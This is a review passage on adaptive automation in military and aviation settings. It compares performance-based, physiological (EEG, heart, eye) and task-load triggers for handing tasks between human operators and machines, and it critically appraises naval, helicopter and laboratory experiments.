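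Another experiment in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume suggests that timing does matter when load swings widely. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn gave 24 pilots a one-hour flight task that was hard for 20 minutes, easy for 20 and hard again for 20. One group had help with steering in the hard phases and took over engine monitoring for ten minutes in the easy one. They did better on all three parts of the task than a group with no switching, and rated their workload lower. A third group, which received the same kinds of switch at the wrong times, did no better than the group with none. But the researchers timed the good schedule to match difficulty levels they had set in advance, not the pilots' measured performance. The result supports matching help to load, but it does not show whether a performance score would be a useful trigger.

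### How the scoring rule can mislead

Miller's own experiment was a response to participants in earlier studies who had admitted to ignoring the difficult image task and quickly clicking through easy ones, such as the warning lights. These fast responses lowered the tally that triggered the automation, so the software recorded good performance and did not help, even though participants were neglecting their most important task.

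She therefore tested a rule that weighted tasks by priority and frequency. A red aircraft counted for five points and an image or a warning light for one. The 32 participants, mostly military employees who were not drone operators, each completed three 15-minute trials with either the weighted or the unweighted rule. The weighted rule did not significantly improve accuracy on the images (69 percent against 68 percent), but participants found the changes of level less surprising. The level also changed about eight times per trial, compared with four under the unweighted rule.

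The settings probably contributed to this. Under the weighted rule, the tally began at 4 and the automation level changed at 0 or 8, so a single red aircraft was enough to change the level. Participants were expected to take 6 to 9 seconds to spot one, but successful responses averaged about 4 seconds. An ordinary response therefore counted as unusually fast and reduced the automation. Even a slight mismatch between a threshold and the system's users can determine how often the system intervenes.

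Miller also compared the operators with their aid, which suggested the right count 80 percent of the time. At the middle level, where operators could see its suggestion and choose freely, they were right 72 percent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. At the highest level, they were right 86 percent of the time, which was better than the aid alone.

### Limits outside the laboratory

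Performance triggers are slow partly because they need several observations to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. In the two-vehicle experiment, four icon changes took about two and a half minutes. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover 45 kilometres in that time, well over half of the 38 nautical miles that de Greef and Arciszewski's students had to watch. Using fewer events would shorten the wait but make the score less reliable. Even with four events, the standard error for a person who notices half of all changes is 25 percentage points. Sixteen events would halve it, but would take ten minutes at the same pace.

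An accuracy score also requires a known right answer. The researchers moved the icons themselves, so their software could tell whether a person had missed one. A warship's command system does not know the true identity of an unknown track, so it cannot score the operator's judgement this way. It can measure response time, but an operator who slows down because a track looks suspicious gets the same score as one who is overwhelmed. A secondary task with known answers would avoid this but add work, so Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest using secondary tasks that are already part of the soldier's job. Because of the delay, they still doubt that performance triggers would be practical in real missions.

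The participants and short sessions further limit the results. The two-vehicle experiment tested young adults on five-minute missions, with the software on for about half the time. Operators could hardly lose skill or awareness through long reliance on automation in such short sessions. Trained operators might also have more spare capacity, which would change how often the automation was triggered and how much it helped.

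No one in these experiments tried to deceive the machine. In Miller's trials, the aid was wrong on six of every thirty images, a rate set in advance regardless of how the operator was doing. Decoys sent during a surge, however, could make an aid less accurate just as the operator's score falls.

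## Experiments that switch on brain, heart and eye signals

Bodily signals may reveal overload before performance drops. When a task gets harder, people often maintain their performance by trying harder, and their bodies can show that effort while their scores still look normal. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system* (Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2018), from the University of Central Florida, gives this as a reason to trigger automation from workload instead of performance.

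### What the sensors pick up

Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and software measures the recording's power in each frequency band. Adaptive automation researchers mostly use theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). The same electrodes can record the P300, a wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices a rare event, such as an odd tone. The wave usually shrinks when the main task leaves less attention for the tone.

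Heart sensors measure pulse rate and its variability, meaning how much the gap between beats changes. Eye trackers measure pupil size and where and how long the person looks. Teo and colleagues also shone light through the forehead to estimate oxygen in the front of the brain and used ultrasound to measure how fast blood flowed to the brain. In earlier experiments with the same tasks, adding a second task made heartbeats more regular, raised theta power at the front of the head, shortened glances and increased a pupil-based measure of mental effort.

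These are group averages, and individuals differ a great deal. Someone with a strong brain response may have a weak heart response, or the reverse. The averages are not always stable either. Janssen and Gaillard found the smallest P300 during expressway driving, which suggested that it was the most demanding kind of driving, but they did not find this again in a second study. Fowler made a simulated landing harder with turbulence and thin air. Flying got worse, but the size of the P300 did not track the decline.

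### One step of the brain-based loop

NASA's brain-based system moves a steering task between person and computer according to the engagement index, 20 × beta / (alpha + theta). Suppose a participant's baseline is 7.0, and theta makes up 40 percent of the power in the recording, alpha 30 percent and beta 20 percent (illustrative figures). The index is 20 × 20 / 70 = 5.7, which is below the baseline, so the participant steers by hand. The steering then becomes harder, and the shares change to 34 percent theta, 26 percent alpha and 26 percent beta. The index for these shares is 20 × 26 / 60 = 8.7, but the software averages over 20 seconds, so the figure it uses rises gradually. It is 6.9 after 8 seconds and 7.2 after 10, which is above the baseline, so the computer takes over the steering. When the participant relaxes, the average falls below 7.0 and the participant steers by hand again.

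The first version of the system responded to whether the index was rising or falling. It could therefore take over tasks from a drowsy person whose engagement had just risen slightly from a very low level. Later versions compare the index with a personal baseline.

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome chose this formula over two others by running the loop both normally and in reverse. In the normal loop, high engagement turns on automation, which lowers engagement, so steering switches often between the person and the automation. In the reversed loop, high engagement leads to more manual work, which keeps engagement high, so switches should be rarer. The chosen formula gave the clearest contrast between the two loops. This result shows that the index responds to whether a person is steering, but not that a high value means overload.

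Theta gives a reason to doubt the engagement index. It is in the denominator, so more theta lowers the index, yet in the Florida experiments theta rose when people had more to do. The findings may be compatible, because the Florida group found the rise at the front of the head, while NASA's electrodes were at the top and back. But if heavy mental work also raised theta at NASA's electrodes, the index would fall and the loop would give an overloaded person more work.

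### Does the timing help, or only the switching?

Early experiments with the index found better steering in the normal loop than in the reversed one. But the normal loop also switches more often, which might itself improve steering. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, tried to separate the effect of switching frequency from that of the loop type.

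Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while counting the high notes in a stream of tones. For 12 students, the loop switched the steering between manual and automatic according to their own brain signals. Another 12 each received the same switches as a partner in the first group. The last 12 received a similar number of switches at random times. Everyone did one 16-minute trial based on the normal loop and one based on the reversed loop. The table gives averages over both trials, and lower figures are better.

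| Measure | Own brain signals | Partner's schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering error | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Workload rating | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

The difference in steering between the groups only just reached statistical significance, while the difference in workload was clear. Students in the first group also had a larger P300 response to the tones, which suggests they had more attention to spare.

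Averaging the two trials hides most of the effect, because in one of them the loop was deliberately set to give help at the wrong moments. Results in the yoked and random groups did not differ significantly between the two trials. If they changed little, the published variance figures imply that students in the first group had a steering error of about 5.8 in the normal loop and 11.3 in the reversed one, with workload ratings of about 44 and 84. On these estimates, steering error in the normal loop was roughly half that of people who got the same switches at moments unrelated to their own state.

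This is the best evidence in the NASA work that the body's signals carry useful information about when to help. But the task was very simple, and the switching was extremely fast. The normal loop switched the steering between manual and automatic 69 times in 16 minutes, or about every 14 seconds. That is shorter than the 20-second window, so the software was usually averaging signals from both modes. Steering with a joystick can switch that often, but a naval operator could hardly keep a mental picture of ten tracks if control of them switched every 14 seconds.

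Researchers also disagree about the effects of rapid switching when no signal triggers it. Prinzel and colleagues cite the experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley as showing that six pilots steered best with 15-second cycles, but Inagaki's review cites it as showing that very short cycles disrupt performance. In a follow-up with nine people, Hadley and colleagues found that 15-second cycles led to better steering but higher workload ratings, and a smaller and later P300 just after each switch. The better steering seemed to take extra effort.

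Bailey and colleagues used the same index and the same yoked comparison with a larger set of tasks. Participants steered, kept two fuel tanks level, watched four gauges for failures that an automatic system had missed, and remembered readings from other dials. The loop could automate only the steering. The researchers analysed data from 36 of the 40 students, who each did three 15-minute trials.

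This time, steering, fuel management, gauge monitoring and workload did not differ significantly between people whose own brain signals controlled the automation and people who got a partner's schedule. The group using their own signals had slightly higher steering error (29.8 against 28.1), but they caught somewhat more failures (87 percent against 77) and rated their workload lower (59 against 63). With 18 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, and these were less than half that size. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but an effect as large as the one Prinzel and colleagues found would probably have shown up.

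One significant result favoured the loop. Before the trials, participants filled in a questionnaire on how readily they trust automated devices. Among those given a partner's schedule, trusting people remembered the dials less well than sceptical people, but the two types did about equally well among those whose own signals drove the loop. Bailey and colleagues had predicted that the loop would help trusting people more. But their analysis tested dozens of effects and interactions, several of which would reach significance by chance, so the finding needs replicating.

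The two experiments also set the baseline differently. Prinzel and colleagues measured it while participants sat quietly, first with their eyes open and then with them closed, while Bailey and colleagues measured it during 20 minutes of practice on the tasks. Either the baseline or the extra tasks could explain the different results. A single measure of engagement cannot show which of several tasks is causing the strain, so steering may have been the wrong task to automate.

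Wilson and Russell made a similar comparison in 2007 with people controlling simulated uncrewed aircraft. They trained a neural network to recognise high workload from bodily signals. Help given when the network detected high workload improved performance more than help given at random, and it worked better when the researchers set the task difficulty for each operator separately.

The controlled evidence therefore favours well-timed help over badly timed help, with one clear failure to find the benefit. There is much less evidence on whether switching automation on and off is better than leaving it on. Neither Prinzel and colleagues nor Bailey and colleagues had a group with constant automation, so their results don't show whether a designer who could automate the steering for the whole flight should do so.

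### Fitting the trigger to one person

The Florida researchers dealt with individual differences by choosing which signals to use for each person based on how that person's body responded. Their 62 participants, all psychology students, acted as soldiers working with a ground robot. As in Rusnock's simulation, they reported changes to icons on a map and watched the robot's camera view for armed people.

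Each student first did five minutes of the map task alone and five minutes of both tasks together. The software compared the two recordings and kept the measures that changed as that student's markers. During the later missions, it calculated the share of these markers that had moved by at least half a standard deviation, as they had when the second task was added. It took a new sample every 30 seconds, each covering the previous two minutes. When the share passed a threshold in three samples in a row, the robot announced that it would assist, and from then on a beep sounded whenever an icon changed.

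Before the experiment, Teo and colleagues tested the method on recordings from a different group of people, and it triggered more often with two tasks than with one. It worked less well in the live experiment. Each student did two 15-minute missions. In the easy one they only watched the map, and in the hard one the camera task was added after five minutes. The second task clearly overloaded people, since among students who never received help, the share of changes they identified correctly fell from about 65 to 44 percent. Yet the software triggered help for only 15 of the 62 students in the hard mission, and for 10 in the easy mission, where it should not have triggered at all.

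Six students triggered the automation in both missions, four only in the easy one and nine only in the hard one. If difficulty had no effect, a split at least as uneven as four to nine would still occur about a quarter of the time. So the live trigger did not clearly distinguish overload from ordinary work.

Students who had not triggered the aid within ten minutes received it anyway for the last five minutes, and Teo and colleagues compared them with the students who had triggered it. In the hard mission, the share of correct answers rose from 39 to 56 percent for the students who had triggered the aid and from 44 to 52 percent for the others. Teo and colleagues conclude that the individually triggered aid was largely superior.

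The comparison is much weaker than a yoked one. The students were not assigned to the groups at random, and those who triggered the aid started lower, which left them more room to improve. The final difference of 4 points is well within what chance would produce. The aid could also start three minutes into the hard mission, while the student still had only one task, so part of the measured period was easier for anyone who triggered it that early. The experiment had no group with randomly timed aid or constant aid.

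The aid also had drawbacks. In the hard mission, students misjudged the type of change 12 percent of the time with the beep and 8 percent without it. They also spotted slightly fewer armed people with the beep, perhaps because it drew their attention to the map. In the easy mission, students who had triggered the aid raised more false alarms than before. Among students who received the aid at the end, the workload index rose slightly when the aid arrived.

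### Recognising workload in a recording

Studies that classify workload from recordings report much higher success. Humphrey and Kramer (1994) distinguished easy from hard versions of two tasks with 90 percent accuracy, using 1 to 11 seconds of brain responses. They chose which versions to compare after looking at the average results, which probably made the versions easier to tell apart. Vogl and colleagues recorded heart and eye signals from 24 Army aviators and combined them with performance scores and workload ratings. A statistical analysis of these measures was about 97 percent accurate at identifying which of two display designs a pilot had used. Vogl and colleagues still judged that live control by such signals was not yet feasible, so their controller ran on the IMPRINT task model.

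An analyst working on a recording can discard bad stretches, use data from the whole session and choose between conditions that are known to differ. A live trigger must decide immediately from past data alone, and it has to deal with every state between those conditions. It also changes what it is measuring, because a person who has just received help behaves differently from the person whose data trained the classifier. Classification accuracy doesn't measure whether the resulting help is any good, as the beep showed.

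Newer work has often estimated the operator's state without changing the automation in response. For example, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, estimated the workload, trust and sense of risk of 20 people in a driving simulator. They used no bodily sensors, only whether the road was difficult, whether the driver was using the automation, and occasional ratings that drivers gave at stops. The software produces a range of states that fit what it has observed so far, rather than a single best guess. These ranges predicted whether a driver would keep using the automation, up to a minute ahead, better than a standard probabilistic method did.

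Jeevanandam and Jain cite several experiments in which automation that responded to a person's estimated state improved performance or safety. Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues cite 2016 work on air traffic control by Aricò and colleagues as an example of handing over tasks according to workload measured from the body, in *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2022).

### What goes wrong

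Delay depends mainly on how much data the software averages. The NASA index can react in about 10 seconds but switches back and forth constantly. The Florida system is steadier and slower. If a sample has to contain at least a minute of hard work before it counts as high, the third such sample comes about two minutes after the load rises. The Florida system was hardly faster than the performance trigger used by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, which needed two and a half minutes to score four icon changes, although physiological triggers are supposed to be faster.

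A second fault is that models which classify mental states often fail when the operator or the surroundings change, as Vogl and colleagues observe. The three experiments described in detail above each calibrated and tested the system in a single session, so they cannot show whether the same settings would work on another day. Laboratories also control things that a ship's crew would not, such as caffeine, which the Florida students had to avoid for two hours beforehand and the Army's pilots for 16. Preparation takes time too. The three-hour Florida session yielded about 40 minutes of scored work, and Prinzel and colleagues had to scrape each participant's scalp lightly and apply gel to get a clean signal.

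The most serious problem is that the signals can also show strain in someone who is succeeding. Teo and colleagues suggest this explains some of the needless triggers in the easy mission, since some people try harder than the task requires or strain to keep distracting thoughts away. They also note that people sometimes enjoy a heavy workload and perform better under it, so the automation could take tasks away from an operator who was coping well.

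Signals that suggest a heavy workload can have other causes. General stress affects many of the measures, and in combat fear would presumably do so whether or not the operator had too many tracks. Wesensten and colleagues recorded ten men before and after a rapid simulated climb to 4,300 metres and found that the P300 shrank, as it does under heavy work. Kohn and colleagues note that total workload also includes demands from outside the system, such as a conversation or a distraction. Taking system tasks away doesn't remove those demands, and it reduces the engagement that supports the operator's situation awareness. Their remedies include milder steps than a takeover, such as postponing minor tasks or grouping similar ones.

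Automation can do less harm through false triggers if it acts less often and avoids disrupting what the operator is watching. In work on route planning for uncrewed aircraft, Afergan (2014) changed the task only when the software was highly confident in its estimate of the operator's state, and altered only parts of the display that the operator had no reason to watch. But high confidence usually requires either more data, which takes time, or an unmistakable signal, which may come only when the operator is already in trouble.

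## Simulator trials with professional crews that switch on task load

A trigger can also measure the amount of incoming work, which requires no electrodes. De Greef and Arciszewski, working with the Dutch research organisation TNO, based a switching design on this idea, and Royal Netherlands Navy crews tried it in a simulator.

### Two pictures of every track

Many laboratory systems hand a whole task to the machine, such as all target recognition. The Dutch design divides the work by track instead. An operator identifies tracks one after another, so the machine can identify ten and leave the other 24 to the operator. De Greef and Arciszewski found this division easier to formalise than one by task, and easier for naval users to understand.

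The operator and the machine assess every track at the same time, and the system stores their conclusions separately. A takeover can therefore be quick, because the system only has to change whose conclusion the ship uses.

The four levels of automation differ in what happens when the operator and the machine disagree. Suppose an operator has labelled an aircraft neutral because it was following a civil air lane. The aircraft then leaves the lane and descends, and the machine changes its label to suspect. At the two lower levels, *advice* and *consent*, the neutral label stands until the operator changes it, and the machine signals the disagreement only at *consent*. At the two higher levels, *veto* and *system*, the machine's label takes effect at once, and the machine announces the change only at *veto*. The level can differ between tracks and between tasks, and the crew can agree beforehand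 how much authority the machine may have.

De Greef and Arciszewski use "global aiding" for relief from general overload and "local aiding" for the separate, range-based safety net for a single missed track. One of the safety net's checks can use the minimum range inside which a weapon no longer works. Local aiding also covers operators who are putting off a decision with serious consequences, but range checks cannot distinguish an officer who has forgotten a track from one who is hesitating because the track might be a civilian aircraft or a decoy.

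### Signs that the operator is falling behind

The relief mechanism uses four measurements. The two track counts estimate the load the situation imposes, based on the cognitive task load model, and the other two estimate how well the operator is coping. Each can rise for reasons other than the one the design assumes.

| Measurement | What the design infers from a rise | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
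| Total number of tracks | More information to process | Routine traffic that needs little attention |
| Number of unknown, suspect or hostile tracks | Harder thinking | Missing sensor data, which a takeover cannot supply |
| Reaction time to signals | An overloaded operator | An operator investigating a difficult case |
| Disagreements between the human and machine pictures | An operator whose picture is out of date | An operator who knows something the machine doesn't |

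De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, first tested a trigger based on reaction time alone. They used recordings of eight Dutch warfare officers at a new workstation without adaptive help to check when the trigger would have operated. The system had signalled an officer only when new evidence made its assessment of a track differ from the officer's. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average to respond, with a standard error of 3 seconds, so the researchers set that officer's threshold at 35.9 seconds. Any slower response would have increased the machine's authority.

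In one scenario of about 25 minutes, this officer received 21 signals and exceeded the threshold seven times. The threshold is probably too tight because it is based on the standard error, which measures how precisely the researchers know the average, and single responses vary much more than that. If each of the three scenarios supplied about 21 responses, the standard deviation of those responses was about 24 seconds, and a threshold one standard deviation above the average would have been about 57 seconds. Many of the seven slow responses may therefore have been ordinary variation.

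The signals also came unevenly, with none for more than seven minutes in the middle of the scenario and then five within seven seconds near the end. A trigger based on reaction time would have had no data during that gap. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that performance measures needed to be supplemented with data about the situation.

They also proposed a forecast that would extend each track's course and speed a few minutes ahead and count the tracks about to enter the operator's sector, so the system could act before the operator fell behind. Such a forecast covers only objects that the sensors have already detected, so it would miss a missile that first appears at close range.

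By 2009 the design also counted disagreements between the officer and the machine. In earlier TNO work, officers' workload ratings had risen and fallen with the density of signals, each of which marks a disagreement. De Greef and Arciszewski accept that a human and a machine will sometimes differ, but they interpret a growing number of differences as a sign that the human is struggling. This is reasonable when the machine's picture is more up to date than the officer's. However, an officer may have learned from the coastguard by text message that a suspicious boat is only fishing. If the machine lacks that information, the officer's correct label adds to the count that leads to a takeover. When the machine's picture is wrong, the officers who reject it most often therefore appear to be the most overloaded.

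The count also has to leave out tracks the machine is already handling. Operators have little reason to keep updating their own view of those tracks, so disagreements about them would accumulate and prevent a handback.

### Students and track counts

The experiment with eighteen students tested whether the counts reflect workload, without any automation taking over work. The students' ratings rose with each step from 9 tracks to 34. *Eye Movement as Indicators of Mental Workload to Trigger Adaptive Automation* (De Greef, Lafeber and colleagues, 2009) reports a very large effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.92. Part of the effect may have come from the display itself, because students who could see 34 tracks knew the scenario was busy.

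Eye tracking produced usable recordings from 13 of the 18 students. Their eyes rested on a track for an average of 249 milliseconds in the lightest scenario, 288 in the middle one and 335 in the heaviest. Pupil diameter rose from 4.96 to 5.07 millimetres between the lightest and middle scenarios, but the further rise to 5.09 in the heaviest was not statistically significant, so it did not distinguish a normal load from an overload, as a trigger must. The speed and length of eye movements did not differ between scenarios.

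Even the fixation times would need calibration for each person. The standard deviation in average fixation time between students was more than 100 milliseconds, which is larger than the whole increase from the lightest scenario to the heaviest. The system can read a track count without calibration, but the count is the same for an expert and a novice.

### Officers and assistants at a realistic console

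The second naval experiment involved four warfare officers and four warfare officer assistants, all with several years of operational experience. Each worked alone at a console with four touchscreens, connected to a simulated ship. After a day of instruction and practice, they spent the next day on scenarios of about 20 minutes. They had to steer and defend the ship, identify everything around it, and direct a helicopter, which could investigate distant vessels but also added to their work.

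Navy experts helped write four scenarios, all intended to impose a heavy load. Two involved conventional air and surface warfare, and the other two involved smuggling among civilian traffic, with the possibility of a terrorist attack.

Performance was clearly better when the system could adapt, but reported workload and trust did not change. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, a 2010 journal paper evidently on the same trial, reports an efficiency gain of 60 percent overall and 65 percent in the more complicated asymmetrical scenarios. De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx found no negative side effects.

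The 60 percent gain with experienced crews is impressive, but the trial compared adaptive help only with no adaptive help, so it does not show whether constant automation would have done as well. Efficiency also tends to rise whenever a machine does part of the work, and higher efficiency does not mean the identifications were correct. Eight people are too few to rule out side effects. If a problem affected one operator in ten, a group of eight would include no affected operators 43 percent of the time.

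The trial is also limited evidence for using track counts as a trigger, because the adaptive mode switched mainly on performance measures and less on the load that the situation imposed. The student experiment linked track counts to workload but had no automation, so neither experiment tested a trigger based mainly on counts.

De Greef and Arciszewski then analysed the runs without adaptive help to see whether their measurements followed the difficulty of the work. The smuggling scenarios had a larger share of ambiguous tracks, and in them operators left more new tracks waiting for a first look, responded more slowly to signals and had more signals outstanding. The differences were largest in the first four or five minutes, which suggests that the measurements can show when an operator needs help as well as which scenario is harder. But some of the statistical tests treated each 80-second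 slice of a run as independent, so the results are less certain than the published significance levels imply.

Despite this unfinished work, workload ratings were no higher in the smuggling scenarios. The researchers think operators protected themselves by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving other tracks unidentified. One said that his workload "should have been five for much of the time", the top of the scale, because he had not finished the work. Limiting effort this way makes sense on an eight-hour watch, when nobody knows how long the demand will last. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore warn against triggers that rely only on human indicators of workload. A crew that has lowered its standards may report a comfortable load, and physiological measures would presumably show one too.

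The same behaviour may explain why adaptive help improved performance without making the work feel easier. Operators may have used the time it saved to deal with tracks they would otherwise have left, much as Rusnock's simulated operator used saved time to respond to more events. If so, adaptive automation at sea lets one person cover a larger area but does not necessarily give them more time to think about a doubtful track.

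In the smuggling scenarios, warfare officers left more signals unanswered than assistants did. Officers are trained to concentrate on possible threats while an assistant completes the general picture, but in this trial each worked alone. A trigger that counted unanswered signals would have treated the officers as more overloaded, although they were following their training. Such a trigger would need different settings for different roles.

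The threats followed a script, apart from shifts of a minute or two depending on where an operator sent the helicopter. Ambiguous tracks made the scenarios difficult, but de Greef and Arciszewski describe no attempt to mislead the machine and no opponent who knew what would trigger a takeover. The reported gain therefore applies to a machine whose tactical picture is generally accurate.

### Help above a traffic threshold

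Unlike the naval trial, a 1997 study by Hilburn and colleagues, summarised in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, compared different schedules for automation. Military air traffic controllers used software that worked out the best descent path for each aircraft. It was on all the time, only when traffic exceeded a threshold, or only when traffic was light. Pupil size and heart rate variability indicated that controllers' workload was best managed when the software came on only in heavy traffic.

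This is the most direct evidence for switching automation according to task load, because the adaptive schedule did better than both constant help and badly timed help. Its advantage over constant help is puzzling, since controllers with the constant aid had the same software during the busy periods. Working by hand in quiet periods may have kept the controllers familiar with the traffic, so they could use the aid more easily when they needed it. Alternatively, supervising the aid in light traffic may have been extra work.

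Pupil width may not be a reliable measure of workload. In heavy traffic, controllers' pupils were about as wide with the aid always on as with no aid, possibly because the pupils could not widen further. The Dutch students' pupil width also did not distinguish a normal load from a heavy one. Workload findings do not show whether the controllers kept aircraft apart more safely.

In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested a trigger based on controllers' decisions in a simplified air traffic task. Adaptive support improved safety and efficiency but not workload ratings, and more of it increased frustration and reduced acceptance.

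Counting traffic is also easier in civil airspace than at sea in wartime. Most civil aircraft identify themselves and follow filed plans, so a controller's aid can calculate a descent path without having to identify the aircraft. The naval system has to infer identity from behaviour, and the difficulty of doing so depends heavily on how many tracks are ambiguous.

### A restrained assistant in a helicopter

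Counts show that there is too much work but not which part is causing trouble. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, tried to identify the cause. They built an "associate" for a military transport helicopter and tested it with trained military pilots in a simulator at the Bundeswehr University Munich. One pilot flies while the other commands the mission and, in this concept, also directs several uncrewed aircraft that scout the route.

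The associate's task model lists how much each crew task demands of eight mental resources, such as judging spatial layouts by eye or giving spoken answers. The software turns the mission plan into a timeline of small tasks and, like Rusnock's model, uses a conflict matrix to total the demands of overlapping tasks. It also uses the pilots' gaze, control inputs and speech to infer what they are doing.

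It has three triggers. The first is a predicted workload peak, a coming period when combined demand exceeds a threshold. The second is a neglected task, which the plan required by now but the crew has not done. The third is a critical event that the software cannot predict, such as a system failure or a threat to one of the uncrewed aircraft.

The associate intervenes as little as possible. If the crew is already working on the problem, it does nothing. If they are not, it simulates whether they could deal with the problem on top of their current tasks. If they could, it only draws their attention to the problem with a message on a cockpit display. If they could not, it simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution that the pilot can accept with one button, or by letting the planning software do more. It takes over a task only when the crew cannot cope and the risk is high. A synthetic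 voice then announces what the associate has done, and the display keeps a list of these actions.

This restraint depends on the crew having some spare capacity. The conditions for a takeover are that the crew has none and the risks are high, and a surge may bring both. The rules keep the associate out of ordinary difficulties, but they would do little to limit its role in a heavy attack.

Brand and Schulte describe two interventions in detail. In one, a commander who was busy with one uncrewed aircraft forgot to send another to scout the next part of the route. The associate predicted a workload peak and had the planning software propose the missing task. The helicopter was about to enter that stretch, so the associate also accepted the proposal. In the other, a pilot was taking off in a heavily loaded helicopter while enemy troops approached. He had not completed the after-takeoff checklist,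 which includes switching on the equipment that protects the helicopter against enemy sensors and weapons. Taking off and finding his position on the map both required him to judge spatial layouts by eye, so the associate completed the checklist for him. He rated its support six out of seven.

The researchers then reviewed 45 interventions with the crews. Pilots felt supported in 84 percent of cases, found 87 percent of the interventions useful and considered the type of intervention appropriate in 93 percent. The timing was appropriate in 78 percent, and pilots clearly understood the type of intervention in 78 percent as well. They thought the associate took away too much work in 11 percent of cases and gave too little help in 14 percent. Brand and Schulte propose announcing takeovers in advance to make the system easier to follow.

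They also credit the associate with preventing the loss of the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. This shows the software could catch serious errors in complex missions. But no crew flew the same missions without it, so the trial cannot show how many of these errors the pilots would have corrected themselves, or whether some happened because pilots expected the associate to catch them. Brand and Schulte chose an exploratory design without hypotheses because expert pilots are scarce and the missions are too complex to repeat exactly. Pilots' ratings of software that has just helped them are better evidence of acceptance than of safety.

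The two detailed interventions also involved a different kind of decision from the naval ones. The mission plan already called for scouting the route, and procedure required the checklist, so the associate had to detect that a known task was undone and then do it. A naval system that takes over identification has to decide what an unfamiliar aircraft is, which no plan or checklist specifies.

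## Experiments on who decides the switch and on taking tasks back

Brand and Schulte's helicopter associate took over tasks without asking the crew only when they had no capacity left and the risk was high. Designers disagree about whether a machine should do so even then. Software can reassign a task in a fraction of a second, while an overloaded operator may not notice the overload or may have no time to reassign the work. But an operator who did not choose the switch may not know it happened, and may lose confidence in a system that keeps reassigning tasks.

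The time an operator spends giving consent depends on how the system asks for it. In the earlier illustration, each track needs 2 seconds of attention a minute, so a machine that takes 10 of 34 tracks saves the operator 20 seconds a minute. If the operator must approve each transfer separately, at 2 seconds each, the approvals use up the whole saving in the first minute, when the operator most needs help. A single approval for all ten might take 4 seconds, but the operator would then be accepting ten judgements without looking at any of them.

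### The case for leaving it to the operator

In adaptable automation, the operator decides when tasks move. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argued for it by comparing the machine to a human team. (Christopher Miller is not the Miller who tested scoring rules for performance triggers.) A good supervisor sometimes delegates a whole goal and sometimes a single step. To delegate to a machine this way, the operator and the machine need a shared model of how large tasks break down into smaller ones. Miller and Parasuraman's prototype, for planning the missions of uncrewed aircraft, borrows from a sports team's playbook, in which the captain names a play and the others know their parts. The supervisor can name a play quickly and add detail when there is time. By 2022 Gloria Calhoun, whose Air Force group had run many of the experiments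 on performance triggers, was also arguing for adaptable automation over adaptive.

Some experiments support letting operators decide when to switch. Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014), in *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, reviewed the evidence for designers of nuclear control rooms. In several studies, people who could delegate tasks to automation performed better, and they did best when the options included very broad delegation. In two studies, just having the broad option helped even when people had to go back to doing everything by hand. Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues found in 2012 that operators supervising several vehicles noticed more changes and were more confident in their decisions when they set the automation level themselves than when a performance trigger set it, but their workload was higher.

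The main objection to letting operators decide when to delegate is that deciding is itself a task, and overloaded people drop tasks. People also tend to keep work they could give away. Sauer, Nickel and Wastell compared adaptable automation of a simulated industrial process with three fixed levels, and the adaptable version performed worst except when the automation failed. Participants had chosen low levels of automation, and when it failed, they did about as well as people whose automation acted only with their consent.

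### A space bar against a brain signal

The second of Bailey and colleagues' two experiments measured the burden of deciding when to switch. A new group of students, rather than the engagement index, controlled the switches by pressing the space bar whenever they wanted the computer to steer. The computer then steered for 10 seconds, the average length of an automatic spell in the first experiment, and returned the task. As before, each student had a yoked partner whose steering switched at the same times.

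The students with control had 43 percent more error than their partners in keeping two fuel tanks level, and they rated their workload at 73 out of 100, against 60. Since both groups had identical help, the difference must come from having to decide when to use it. The added burden was probably watching their own performance for signs that they needed help, rather than pressing the bar, because most students had the automation on for only about 7 percent of the time, or some six presses in a 15-minute trial.

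Bailey and colleagues also found that the students who used the automation the most steered the worst and reported the highest workload. They suggested that invoking the automation distracted the students, but the students could equally have used it more because they were struggling.

Bailey and colleagues then compared the students who pressed the space bar with those whose brain signals had controlled the switching. Only workload ratings differed significantly, averaging 73 for the space bar and 59 for the brain signal. They did not assign people at random between the two experiments, but the two yoked groups gave similar ratings (63 and 60), so the samples were probably comparable. The result favours automatic switching on workload but does not show which method gives better performance. The manual control was also unusually demanding, because a person who must ask again every 10 seconds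 makes far more decisions than one who hands over a task until further notice.

### Four hours of noise

Fifteen-minute trials with students provide little evidence about tired or stressed operators. Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated process control task, then tested them in a four-hour session that was partly quiet and partly noisy. Events in the process triggered changes in automation for one group, a fall in the operator's performance triggered them for another, and people in a third group made the changes themselves.

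No method clearly produced better performance. But with about twelve people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected only very large differences, of more than one standard deviation. The people who controlled the switch themselves managed the process more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those with the performance trigger reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety. A takeover after a mistake may feel like a reprimand, which would explain why the event trigger did not have the same effect.

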